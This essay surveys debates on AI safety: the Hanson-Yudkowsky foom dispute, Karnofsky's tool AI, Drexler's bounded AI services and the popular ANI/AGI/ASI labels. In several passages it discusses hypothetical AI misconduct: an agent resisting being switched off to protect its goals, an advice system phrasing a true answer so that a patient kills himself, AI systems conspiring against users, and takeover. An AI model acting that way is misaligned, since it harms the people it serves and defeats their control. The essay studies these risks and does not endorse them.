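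They argued that an AI that can rewrite itself will probably keep the goals it started with, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people. They did not claim that those goals would be wrong, and a good initial design could have lasting good effects. In *Review of SuperIntelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research. If Davis was right, such a design might be easier to achieve, and even a very powerful general system might be safe.

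Breadth alone does not make an AI dangerous. Legg and Hutter's table-keeping program is more general than Deep Blue by their measure, but nobody would fear it, because it is not very good at anything. The danger from a brilliant system that only answered questions would come mainly from whoever used the answers. Self-improvement may not require breadth either, since Good's argument relied only on skill at designing machines. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that an AI that excelled at improving its own intelligence could use that one ability to acquire the others. In that case, breadth would be a result of the intelligence explosion, and a warning system triggered by breadth would go off too late.

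A system's breadth matters more once people try to stop it. Yudkowsky observed that Kasparov could easily have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table, if the rules had let him. Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted this. A person with poisoned meat can likewise defeat a tiger that would win any direct fight. However strong a narrow system is, its opponents can move the contest outside its domain. A sufficiently capable general system might foresee such a move.

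A system would try to prevent people from switching it off only if it had a reason to, and the definitions differ on whether a generally intelligent system must have one. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as steering the future, and Legg and Hutter defined it as success in collecting reward. Anything highly intelligent in either sense is pursuing a goal, and being switched off would usually interfere with that goal. Nilsson's employment test does not require a system to have goals of its own, because a system could pass by doing each job when asked and nothing in between.

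## One general system or many narrow ones: the dispute of 2008 to 2019

From 2008 on, safety writers argued about whether powerful AI would be one program that could do every job in Nilsson's test or many programs that each did one. If it is a single general agent, its goals matter a great deal. With many limited systems under different owners, the main concerns are how people use them and how they interact, and it is less obvious that any one system could take over.

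### Minds as cities and minds as cars

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they shared. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which also includes the transcript of a second debate, held live in 2011. They used "foom" to mean an intelligence explosion in one place, in which an AI becomes far smarter than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-written program would go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10 percent.

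Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about how fast AI would advance and whether one project could leave all the others behind, but their answers depended on what they thought general intelligence consists of. Hanson thought "intelligence" was a name for a vast range of useful abilities. He compared a mind to New York City, where the land is worth trillions of dollars, but not because of any single feature. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and nobody understands New York well enough to design a replacement that is suddenly far better. Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a definite function. If so, one team could get far ahead of the others in building it.

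Hanson's main historical case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools, and he was years ahead of nearly everyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop of tools improving tools was too weak, because a better word processor does not rewire its user's brain. But if an AI finds a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can rewrite its own memory accordingly and use the improvement on its next problem.

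Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA and much of the large-scale structure of our brains, but no chimpanzee can do science. He inferred that a better mental design can make a species competent at almost everything. Hanson attributed the difference to culture, because language let people pass on what they had learned until they had accumulated far more than any individual could discover. Both explanations fit the facts, and only one species has developed such broad abilities, so the comparison could do little to settle the dispute.

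They also disagreed about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project after Eurisko. Lenat had decided that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, so his staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Hanson admired the result and expected developers of serious AI projects to want to import it. Yudkowsky considered nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless label to see what the program could still do. He said Deep Blue would play exactly the same chess, while Cyc might still be able to count but would have no knowledge of the real world. Hanson answered that the same replacement would wreck a person's ability to hold a conversation.

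### What each view predicted

If Hanson was right, AI would develop much as cars and aircraft did. Many firms would make many small gains, their designs would converge, and improvements would spread. Broad ability would come late, after people had built up a great deal of content and software for particular tasks. Hanson described the scenario he doubted in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In that scenario, a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources tiny by world standards, then find a big innovation in the AI's architecture. Yudkowsky thought this could happen, because perhaps ten insights stood between the programs of the day and human-level AI, and possibly only one or two important ones.

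In 2023 a blogger searched the book for predictions that could by then be checked against events, and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably not | Yes | Yudkowsky, so far |
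| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help the others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes | Hanson, on one reading |
| Can a good design do without most human knowledge? | No | Yes | Unclear |

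The blogger gave Hanson a slight lead overall. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to form concepts that other systems could not use, even other systems with the same design. In practice, developers routinely take a network that one team has trained and adapt it to a different task. He had also guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. The large advances after 2012 used far more computing power than that.

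The last question in the table is unclear because the evidence conflicts. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, as evidence for his view, but GPT-4 and similar models learned from a large fraction of everything people have written.

Yudkowsky also accepted that a special-purpose program could beat people at chess, but he doubted that a program that did only biology research could do it at a human level. He thought a system good enough to replace a biologist would be able to learn many other jobs. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a partial counterexample. It did important work in biology without being general, but it replaced only one step of a biologist's work.

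It is harder to judge who better predicted the breadth of language models. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected developers to train separate systems for separate domains. The blogger searched the book for a matching prediction by Yudkowsky and found no clear one. Still, one network that can translate, summarize and write programs seems to fit Yudkowsky's view of intelligence better than Hanson's. It also got its abilities from an enormous stock of human knowledge, as Hanson would have expected, and it came from a large industry with huge amounts of computing power. Language models combine a compact design with a mass of content, which both men had tended to treat as rival explanations of intelligence.

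One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* questioned the scoring, suspecting that the blogger had interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have agreed with. The blogger had admitted that both men's views were hard to pin down. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the writer Scott Alexander judged Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008, because Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains and machine learning had advanced much faster than brain copying. Alexander thought the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over the case for gradual change.

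Yudkowsky's original picture still has defenders. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that a new kind of AI will replace language models and need very little computing power to train. It might take 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. If that is right, we can learn little from the history of language models about the systems that matter most, but the evidence for the prediction may also come very late.

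### Tool AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that advanced AI systems would act in the world. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned this in a critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. His second objection, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them, so he can follow or ignore them.

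*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both tools and agents calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. A tool then reports that action in a form people can understand, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the system finds two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who read about the first plan would reject it, but an agent might carry it out.

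Karnofsky proposed limiting an AI's autonomy, and a tool in his sense could have abilities of any breadth. He distinguished it from an "oracle", an AI with goals of its own that people confine and allow only to answer questions, because a tool would have no goals to restrain. He thought most software could work this way. For example, Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well show its best few answers with a score for each.

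In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) conceded that a tool AI might turn out to be the best approach, but denied that it would be easy or obviously safe. Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the best action. Hard problems have too many possible actions for any real program to do this. A real program has to search selectively, so its answer depends partly on what its search method happens to find.

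A planning tool that could outdo people at hard problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves, and they did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software.

The system then has to explain its plan. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no person can check. A user could demand plans that people can understand, but then the system is choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In one example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks an advice-only system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system truthfully replies that death is certain, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide,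 which would end the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that software naturally waits for human approval before acting. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's permission, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People remove the approval step whenever it is more trouble than it is worth. His examples are narrow programs whose mistakes mostly do little harm, so the examples do not show that people would give up control where a mistake could be disastrous. However, the Flash Crash involved trading programs of this kind.

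Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, strengthened the case in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would beat tools commercially, because a person who has to approve every step slows the system down. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up or run an experiment. These choices are all actions, so even a system that only gives advice would give better advice with some agency.

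The commercial argument is more worrying for Karnofsky's proposal than the argument about learning. A developer could capture part of the gain in learning by letting a system choose which page to read next, without letting it spend money or send email. But this would not help a company whose competitors have stopped checking every step.

Chatbots that only answer questions fit Karnofsky's idea of a tool quite well, though they are much broader than Google Maps. They show that a system can contain a great deal of knowledge without acting on its own. But developers have since connected the same models to software that carries out their suggestions, which is roughly the change from "report" to "execute" in Karnofsky's definitions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had asked him in 2011 whether that step might be rather trivial.

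### Drexler's AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a fuller alternative at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually pictured AI as the mind of a rational agent, a concept that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He suggested instead studying how people develop AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they make possible.

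Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, treats general intelligence as a property that a collection of systems can have as a whole. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, explained it with a future Google Translate that translates hundreds of languages and handles multilingual puns with ease. It would be superhuman at translation but would still only translate. Evolution had to produce one body that could run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Drexler expected them to build separate systems for different kinds of mental work too.

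Drexler's proposed system sounds like Muehlhauser's Kludge AI, but it was meant to handle new problems, which Kludge AI could not, because some of its services would develop new ones. If a company wanted a robot to inspect bridges, for example, a coordinating system would compare the request with existing services by representing tasks as lists of numbers, with similar tasks having similar lists. It would divide the work among the best matches, perhaps one service for planning routes and another for recognizing cracks, and development services would produce any that were missing. Drexler argued that anyone who judges by behaviour should call this general intelligence, even if no single component could do more than a few things.

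Drexler's model also differs from Good's and Yudkowsky's accounts of the intelligence explosion. It allows very fast progress, and even an intelligence explosion, without a self-modifying agent. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, such as producing training data and testing designs, and the results go into new systems. An assistant that suggests a better learning method doesn't have to install it in itself. People can choose what to develop and monitor the results without approving every technical step.

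Drexler thought this arrangement was safer because each task can have limits on time, resources and scope. A system whose only goal is to translate one page in the next two seconds has very little use for extra resources, and no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. Drexler also proposed having systems with different knowledge compete to suggest plans, while others compete to find flaws in them. None would keep any memory from one job to the next. These conditions would make it hard for the systems to conspire against their users.

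Drexler assumed that someone would eventually build a dangerous agent even with AI services available, and he hoped that the services would by then be good enough to detect and contain it. His more immediate concern was that people would misuse AI. Alexander compared this with Christiano's worry that AI will be better at tasks with a clear score, such as getting clicks, than at vague ones, such as giving readers something of value.

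### Objections to the services model

Alexander doubted that services could do everything. A system planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, could not learn from thousands of past cases. People handle such tasks with common sense, which seems to come from knowing about many subjects. Drexler agreed that such work may need a system that has a fairly complete model of the world, reasons across domains and learns as it goes. He held that this system could still be a service, because it need not be an agent. This large concession on breadth shifts the model considerably from the claim that AI will consist of narrow systems towards the claim that broad systems can have limited jobs.

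Alexander also asked whether agents might be easier to produce, since developers could train a system to succeed in a simulated world, somewhat as evolution trained us, and drives like ours might emerge. Drexler held that human-like skills do not imply human-like goals. In his 2023 reassessment, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (Drexler, 2023), he could point to language models, which had acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no practice at acting in it. This made training in a simulated world look less necessary as a route to agents.

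Alexander's remaining doubt resembles Gwern's argument. People and animals constantly decide where to look, what to read and whom to ask, and Alexander thought that systems that make such choices might at some point outperform those that don't. He also thought that if agents were more effective, somebody would want to build them. He knew that Drexler disagreed but could not understand why. Drexler's reason was that a set of services could perform any function an agent performs, with more opportunities for control. Services may be able to match those functions, but a buyer might still pay a great deal for a program that could take an instruction such as "make me money" and need no further attention.

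Drexler partly revised his position in 2023, writing that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. His report had appeared a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but now a single model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He had argued against AGI partly because packing so many functions into one system would be too complicated, and he thought language models had undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also wrote that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

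He still considered the general model a good fit. Broad language models turned out to be a good starting point for focused services. Developers adapt them to particular tasks through further training and prompt instructions, and combine several models in one product. AI systems were also already generating data to train other AI systems, as he had predicted. However, he noted that a language model without goals of its own can readily play a character who has them, including one with plans for world conquest, and he called this "far from reassuring".

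His defence works partly because a "service" can now mean a role that a general model plays, whereas in 2019 it usually meant a separate system. The revised view is harder to refute, but it still predicts that customers will keep preferring bounded services, under separate limits and checks, to a single agent that runs for months and decides for itself what to do. If such an agent regularly did better work at the same price, Drexler's claim that agents offer no compelling value would be wrong.

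### Transformative AI

By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. That year he defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition let him discuss the future of AI without taking sides on whether it would be one general system or many narrow ones. Hanson had used the same two revolutions as his standard of comparison. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

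A single AGI could meet the definition, and so could Drexler's services or a system that did only scientific research but did it extraordinarily well, because breadth isn't part of it. That suited a funder, who needed to know how soon and how much the world might change, but not what kind of system would change it. The definition also avoided most of the arguments about whether a given machine was truly intelligent.

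A definition based on a system's effect on history is less useful to an engineer, who cannot test a new system for that effect. The effect depends on the system's capabilities, but also on prices, laws and how many people use it. A modest system used in every workplace might be transformative even if a much more capable one in a laboratory is not. A system could also be dangerous before it has transformed anything.

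Later systems can show whether a definition picks out something different from AGI, although they cannot prove the definition wrong. The chatbots of 2023 could do a very wide range of tasks but had not yet changed the economy on anything like the scale of the industrial revolution.

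## The three-stage account in popular writing, 2013 to 2017

Karnofsky and Drexler wanted to discuss the future of AI without assuming that it would lead to one general system. Meanwhile, popular writers gave the public a simpler account in which AI is narrow today, will become general, and will become superintelligent soon afterwards. They called the three stages artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

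### Where the three labels came from

James Barrat, a documentary maker, brought two of the labels, AGI and ASI, to a wide audience in 2013. *Our Final Invention* begins with a story about an AI called the Busy Child, which rewrites its own program until it passes human level (AGI) and then far exceeds it (ASI). Barrat called AGI "the bridge to ASI", but he presented both terms as already in use. His opening chapter does not use the term ANI. When he imagines the Busy Child pretending to have lost its powers, he describes it as going back to "plain old AI".

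*Our Final Invention*, a Scientific American blog review named after the book, uses ANI and attributes the distinction between ANI and AGI to researchers. So the full set of ANI, AGI and ASI probably did not come from Barrat. The list of terms for a Roanoke College class that studied the Busy Child also included AGI and ASI but not ANI.

Tim Urban brought all three labels to a very large readership in January 2015 through his blog, Wait But Why. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) defined ANI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence or efficiency "at a specific thing", which is close to Kurzweil's wording of ten years earlier. In Urban's account, an AGI is at least as capable as a person in all areas, and an ASI is far smarter than any person in all of them.

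Urban described the three labels as categories of "caliber", which suggests a single scale. But a system gets from ANI to AGI mainly by becoming broader, and from AGI to ASI by becoming better at everything. A system that could attempt nearly any task but did many of them badly has no obvious place on this scale. The scale also leaves out autonomy, at least until the superintelligence stage. In his second post on Wait But Why (2015), Urban borrowed Bostrom's description of three ways a superintelligence might work. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues a broad goal on its own. Much weaker systems can also differ in how independently they act.

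Another introduction for the public, the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, has two main categories. It defines narrow AI by its narrow task and AGI as AI that would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task, which is almost Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) set a lower bar, requiring general AI only to replicate most or all human abilities "roughly at or above human level". Someone who read both would not know whether a machine as good as an average person counts as AGI.

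Like Kurzweil, the Institute uses "strong AI" as another name for AGI. It treats consciousness as irrelevant to the danger, because a driverless car that hits you does the same harm whether or not it is conscious.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose online courses have introduced many people to machine learning, teaches the contrast between ANI and AGI to calm people down. Urban used the same two labels to teach nearly the opposite lesson. ANI is a part of AI, so rapid progress in ANI is progress in AI. But Ng thinks many people wrongly conclude that the field has also come much closer to AGI, and he is not sure it has made any progress towards AGI.

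Urban's version spread quickly. The blogger Jason Kottke recommended the posts within two weeks, in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015). By May, Muehlhauser (2015) judged in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that they were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported Urban's explanation that Pandora, a music service, can recommend songs, but "if you ask it for dating advice, it will look at you blankly." BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded an audio version of Urban's first post.

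### What narrow systems can do

Urban's story contains four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- All the AI systems of 2015 were narrow.
- Narrow systems cannot threaten human existence.
- Each advance in narrow AI brings AGI closer.
- AGI will quickly lead to superintelligence.

Urban was largely right about the systems of 2015. His examples included anti-lock brakes, spam filters and the software that assigns an arriving plane to a gate. Muehlhauser pointed out that many such systems did not meet Urban's definition, because they were still worse than people at their one task. Go programs were an example, though he expected them to catch up soon. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

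Some of the examples also stretch the idea of a single task. Urban called Google's search engine "one large ANI brain". He also described phone apps that combine speech recognition with translation, so that someone can say a sentence in one language and hear it in another. If developers can keep combining narrow systems and the result still counts as narrow, it is hard to say where ANI ends. Muehlhauser's Kludge AI raised the same difficulty.

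Urban thought that a faulty narrow system could at worst cause an "isolated catastrophe", such as a power cut, an accident at a nuclear plant or another Flash Crash. Barrat's reviewer in Scientific American argued that ANI was not much of a worry because it can outsmart people only at the one thing it does well, though this is reassuring only if that thing is harmless.

The Future of Life Institute gives autonomous weapons as a counterexample. An army would want weapons that its enemy could not easily switch off, so their own makers might lose control of them too, and an arms race could accidentally start a war with mass casualties. The Institute says this risk exists "even with narrow AI" and grows with the systems' intelligence and autonomy. Mass casualties are not extinction, so Urban's claim could still be true as he worded it. But he was thinking of malfunctions, and these weapons might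 work exactly as designed. Even Barrat's reviewer, who had set ANI aside, suggested banning high-frequency trading as a possible first step against dangerous AI.

### Computing power and three routes to AGI

In the section *The Road From ANI to AGI* of his first post (2015), Urban wrote that AGI would need hardware as powerful as the brain. He used Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) calculations per second. Kurzweil started with someone else's estimate for one region of the brain and scaled it up by weight. For instance, if a region with a hundredth of the brain's weight did 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the whole brain would do 10¹⁶. He tried this with several regions and got similar totals. The method assumes that every gram of brain does about the same amount of computing.

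China's Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of the time, already did 3.4 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. But it had cost $390 million and used 24 megawatts of power, over a million times as much as a brain. Urban therefore followed Kurzweil in asking how much computing power $1,000 would buy. In 2015, that sum bought about 10¹³ calculations per second, a thousandth of the estimate for the brain, and Urban expected it to buy as much as the brain's estimated total by 2025.

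Urban's explanation doesn't support that date. He cited Moore's Law, which he described as a doubling of computing power about every two years. At that rate, computing power would grow only 32-fold in ten years, and a $1,000 computer as powerful as a human brain would arrive in about 2035. A thousandfold gain in ten years requires a doubling every year. His own figures for 1985 to 2015 did show growth that fast, so he was extending that trend instead.

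Muehlhauser thought computing power would probably reach the level of the brain before anyone knew how to build AGI, but he denied that AGI must have that much. A plane doesn't work much like a bird, and an efficient AGI might likewise work differently from a brain and need far less computing power. More computing power lets engineers succeed with a worse design. In another context, he mentioned that an African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as ours, which is a reason to be cautious about estimating intelligence from the size of the hardware.

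Urban admitted that nobody knew how to make the hardware intelligent, and he described three routes.

One was to copy the brain. Engineers might only borrow ideas from it, as they do with artificial neural networks. A network learning to read handwriting starts with random guesses, then strengthens the connections that led to right answers and weakens those that led to wrong ones. Or they might attempt whole brain emulation by slicing up a real brain, scanning the slices and reconstructing the brain in software.

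Muehlhauser replied that neural networks resemble the brain only in the most basic sense. Urban had reported optimistic estimates that scientists could reverse-engineer the brain by 2030, and Muehlhauser suspected that almost no neuroscientists agreed. Urban also claimed that researchers had emulated the brain of a tiny worm, which has 302 neurons compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Muehlhauser answered, "No we haven't." He expected scanning technology and neuroscience to hold emulation back for longer than computing power would.

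Another route was to simulate evolution. Programs would attempt a set of tasks, the best would "breed" by combining half the code of each parent, and the rest would drop out. Urban thought engineers could be much faster than nature, because they could select directly for intelligence and would not have to evolve better ways for cells to produce energy. He also wrote that they would keep only the helpful mutations. But they would have to test each mutation to find out whether it helped, so they would still spend time and computation on the failures. Urban was not sure this route would work.

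Urban thought the most promising route to AGI might be to build a computer that could do AI research and change its own code to make itself smarter. He wrote that most current models for getting to AGI involved this kind of self-improvement. Muehlhauser replied, "They do? Says who?" He expected self-improvement to take AI from AGI to superintelligence, but he thought human engineers would do most of the work of getting to AGI, probably until shortly before they got there. In 2015 almost nobody in the field was working directly on the kind of self-improvement that could set off an intelligence explosion, because it was too far beyond what systems could do. AI systems have since begun to help with the engineering, so the line between human engineering and AI self-improvement is less clear.

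Urban's favourite route to AGI also contradicts his claim that narrow systems cannot threaten human existence. It starts with a computer that has two main skills, which is narrow or very nearly so, and he imagined this computer turning itself into an AGI and then possibly an ASI.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and translation

Urban wrote that most people would guess wrong about which parts of building an AGI are hard. A computer can easily multiply two ten-digit numbers, and computers had already beaten everyone at chess. But he considered it "spectacularly difficult" to make one that could tell a dog from a cat, and Google was spending billions of dollars trying to make one that understood a paragraph from a six-year-old's picture book. He counted calculus, financial strategy and translation as easy for computers, and vision and movement as hard. He explained that animals' ability to see and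 reach has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but multiplication is new to us, so a computer doesn't have to be very good at it to beat us.

Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, and Muehlhauser agreed that it was roughly true. Parts of the list were soon out of date. Urban used CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites display to block automated programs, as an example of text that people can read but software cannot. In October of the same year, the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems could solve CAPTCHAs, and that new systems for recognizing images and speech had repeatedly surprised researchers.

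Muehlhauser objected to calling translation easy. He wrote that after billions of dollars of effort, no machine translation system was as good as a mid-level human translator, and he expected this to remain true for at least another ten years. Urban's two lists also conflict on this point, since translating a paragraph well often requires understanding it. For example, to translate "The bag wouldn't fit in the car because it was too big" into French, a translator has to work out whether the bag or the car was too big, because the French word for "it" is different in each case.

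The ten years ended in May 2025. Machine translation had improved a great deal by then, but that alone does not prove Muehlhauser wrong, because his standard was a mid-level professional. In a fair test, bilingual judges would compare human and machine translations of the same documents without knowing which was which. They would have to count serious mistakes as well as clumsy sentences, because a fluent translation can still have the wrong meaning. The result might also be different for French news stories and Hindi medical leaflets. Muehlhauser didn't say which languages or texts he meant, so his forecast can't be clearly judged unless someone first decides what it covers.

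### Bricks and dead ends

None of Urban's three routes involves extending or combining the narrow systems he had listed. Yet he also wrote that each new ANI innovation "quietly adds another brick onto the road to AGI and ASI". In the next sentence he borrowed a comparison of narrow systems to the amino acids from which life arose on the early Earth. The two comparisons suggest quite different amounts of warning, because a road gets longer with every brick, while amino acids could exist for ages before life arose.

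Muehlhauser knew that Urban was speaking loosely, but he thought that many narrow innovations, and probably most, would contribute nothing to AGI. He thought that, in the history of AI so far, such methods had done well at first and then reached a dead end, and other methods had overtaken them even at their original tasks. He expected this to continue.

Whether Urban or Muehlhauser is right depends partly on what counts as a brick. If a brick is a method, machine translation is evidence for both of them. In 2015 Google Translate relied mainly on statistics about which phrases in one language matched which phrases in another. Google began replacing this method with neural networks in 2016, and the older method contributed little to what followed. But in 2017, Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Muehlhauser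 can be right that most narrow methods are dead ends even if a few turn out to be extremely important. Urban was still wrong to say "each", and in 2015 nobody could have known which methods would matter.

Narrow AI can also contribute money and hardware. The Future of Life Institute wrote that AI's practical value had led Google, Facebook and IBM to invest heavily, which could produce further progress and attract more investment. A system can help in this way even if its developers later throw away all its code. The claim is much easier to defend in this form, but it is less specific to narrow AI. Video games, for example, helped pay for the graphics chips that researchers now use to train neural networks, but nobody regards games as a stage on the way to AGI.

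The most literal reading is that a trained narrow system becomes part of a general one, or grows into one. This was hard to imagine with most of Urban's examples, since training a system to filter spam, for instance, does not help it play chess.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, has since defended a version of the idea in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. He writes that "each narrow task contains the general task", and argues that neural networks seem to form the same internal representation of the world whether developers train them for one task or many. He thinks a powerful enough network, trained to recognize handwriting from enough handwritten treatises, could hold a philosophical conversation in handwriting.

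This may be true of the enormous network he imagines, but that network would have learned from a library of philosophy, so only its official purpose would be narrow. The handwriting recognition programs of 2015 were small and learned from much more limited material. Developers today also tend to work in the opposite direction, starting with a broad model and adapting it to a narrow job, as Drexler noted in 2023.

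The question of bricks affects safety as well as forecasting. Urban supposed that AI developers would give their early systems simple goals, get them working, and plan to revise the goals for safety later. Muehlhauser doubted that this would work, because most early AGI designs might be impossible to make safe whatever their goals. He considered this perhaps his most important comment. He imagined telling a security expert to make Microsoft Windows unhackable within three years. The expert says it's impossible, because Microsoft designed Windows to be easy to use, compatible and cheap. The expert's only chance is to start from a system that other people have spent decades designing for security.

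Muehlhauser later added a note that people who have thought hard about this disagree. If he was right, AGI growing directly out of commercial narrow systems would be bad news, because it would inherit designs that their makers chose for speed and cost. If most of those systems will not lead to AGI, developers have more room to start afresh, but safety researchers have a harder time knowing which designs to study.

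### From AGI to superintelligence

Urban expected the last stage to be fast. His most dramatic claim, in his first post, has an AI reach the level of a four-year-old child, produce a unified theory of physics within an hour, and become 170,000 times as intelligent as a person 90 minutes after that. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay on books by Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom, Berke found that all three books implied a human-level AI with plenty of computing power would quickly turn itself into a superintelligence. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, another introduction for general readers, gives an example of a "moderate" takeoff in which AI is below the level of a smart adult in late 2065 and far above Einstein in 2066.

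In Barrat's story of the Busy Child, an AI improves its intelligence by 3 percent with each rewrite, which takes minutes, and within two days it is a thousand times as intelligent as any human. Going from human level to a thousand times that takes about 234 gains of 3 percent, or one roughly every twelve minutes. The arithmetic works, but the scenario assumes that the last improvements are as easy to find as the first. If each gain were instead 2 percent smaller than the one before (3 percent, then 2.94 percent, and so on), the AI would level off at about 4.4 times human intelligence.

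Nobody knows which of these patterns is closer to the truth. Urban mentioned in his second post that some doubters expect each step in intelligence to be much harder than the last. Muehlhauser's objection to the 90 minutes was that a good deal of knowledge comes from interacting with the world. A learner sometimes has to wait for a slow natural process to finish, and even a one-second experiment is slow compared with a very fast computer.

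Urban's second post also contained evidence that most experts did not share his view. He reported a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the median expert gave only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of AGI, and a 75 percent chance that it would follow within 30. Urban guessed from these figures that the experts would have given a 50 percent chance of a transition within about 20 years. He added 20 years to their median date for AGI, 2040, and got 2060 for superintelligence. Muehlhauser preferred the answers of the top-cited AI scientists in the survey, whose median date for AGI was 2050. Urban's method would then give 2070 for superintelligence.

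Muehlhauser expected self-improvement to follow AGI, but he noted that the view that it would happen very quickly was a minority position. Readers who remembered the 90-minute figure but not the survey would have misjudged what most researchers thought.

### Objections to the labels

By 2017 the three labels were common enough that a footnote in *Thinking Critically About AI 2017* mentioned that discussions of AI often include three levels. They were much less common in research. A commenter on *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)*, a TechTalks column for business readers, had read hundreds of AI papers and could not remember one that used all three terms, although the contrast between specialized and general systems came up.

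The columnist complained that the labels suggest a "false continuum", in which someone starts by working on ANI and finishes with ASI. He said that the labels do not pick out particular technologies or areas of research, and that he had sat through too many corporate and government presentations that began with them. His criticism of the stepwise route is fair. But he also compared AGI to griffins and unicorns, which assumes that nobody will ever build it. Someone could reject the continuum and still worry about AGI, as Muehlhauser did.

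The three labels also fit language models poorly. ChatGPT is far too broad for Urban's phrase "a specific thing", yet a writer for VentureBeat classed it as ANI. SlashGear's *How Close Are We To AI Superintelligence?*, from 2025 or later, puts all current AI in that category, "from chatbots to self-driving cars". With only three labels, anyone who thought chatbots had not reached human-level ability across the board had to call them narrow.

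Agüera y Arcas draws the opposite conclusion, that AI became general when developers began training large language models and people began using them interactively. These models can attempt any task that someone can describe to them, sometimes doing better than a person and sometimes worse. He compares the change to the arrival of ENIAC, a general-purpose computer completed in 1945. Computers then improved enormously for decades without going through another change of that kind. He thinks it is pointless to argue about exactly when improving language models will count as AGI.

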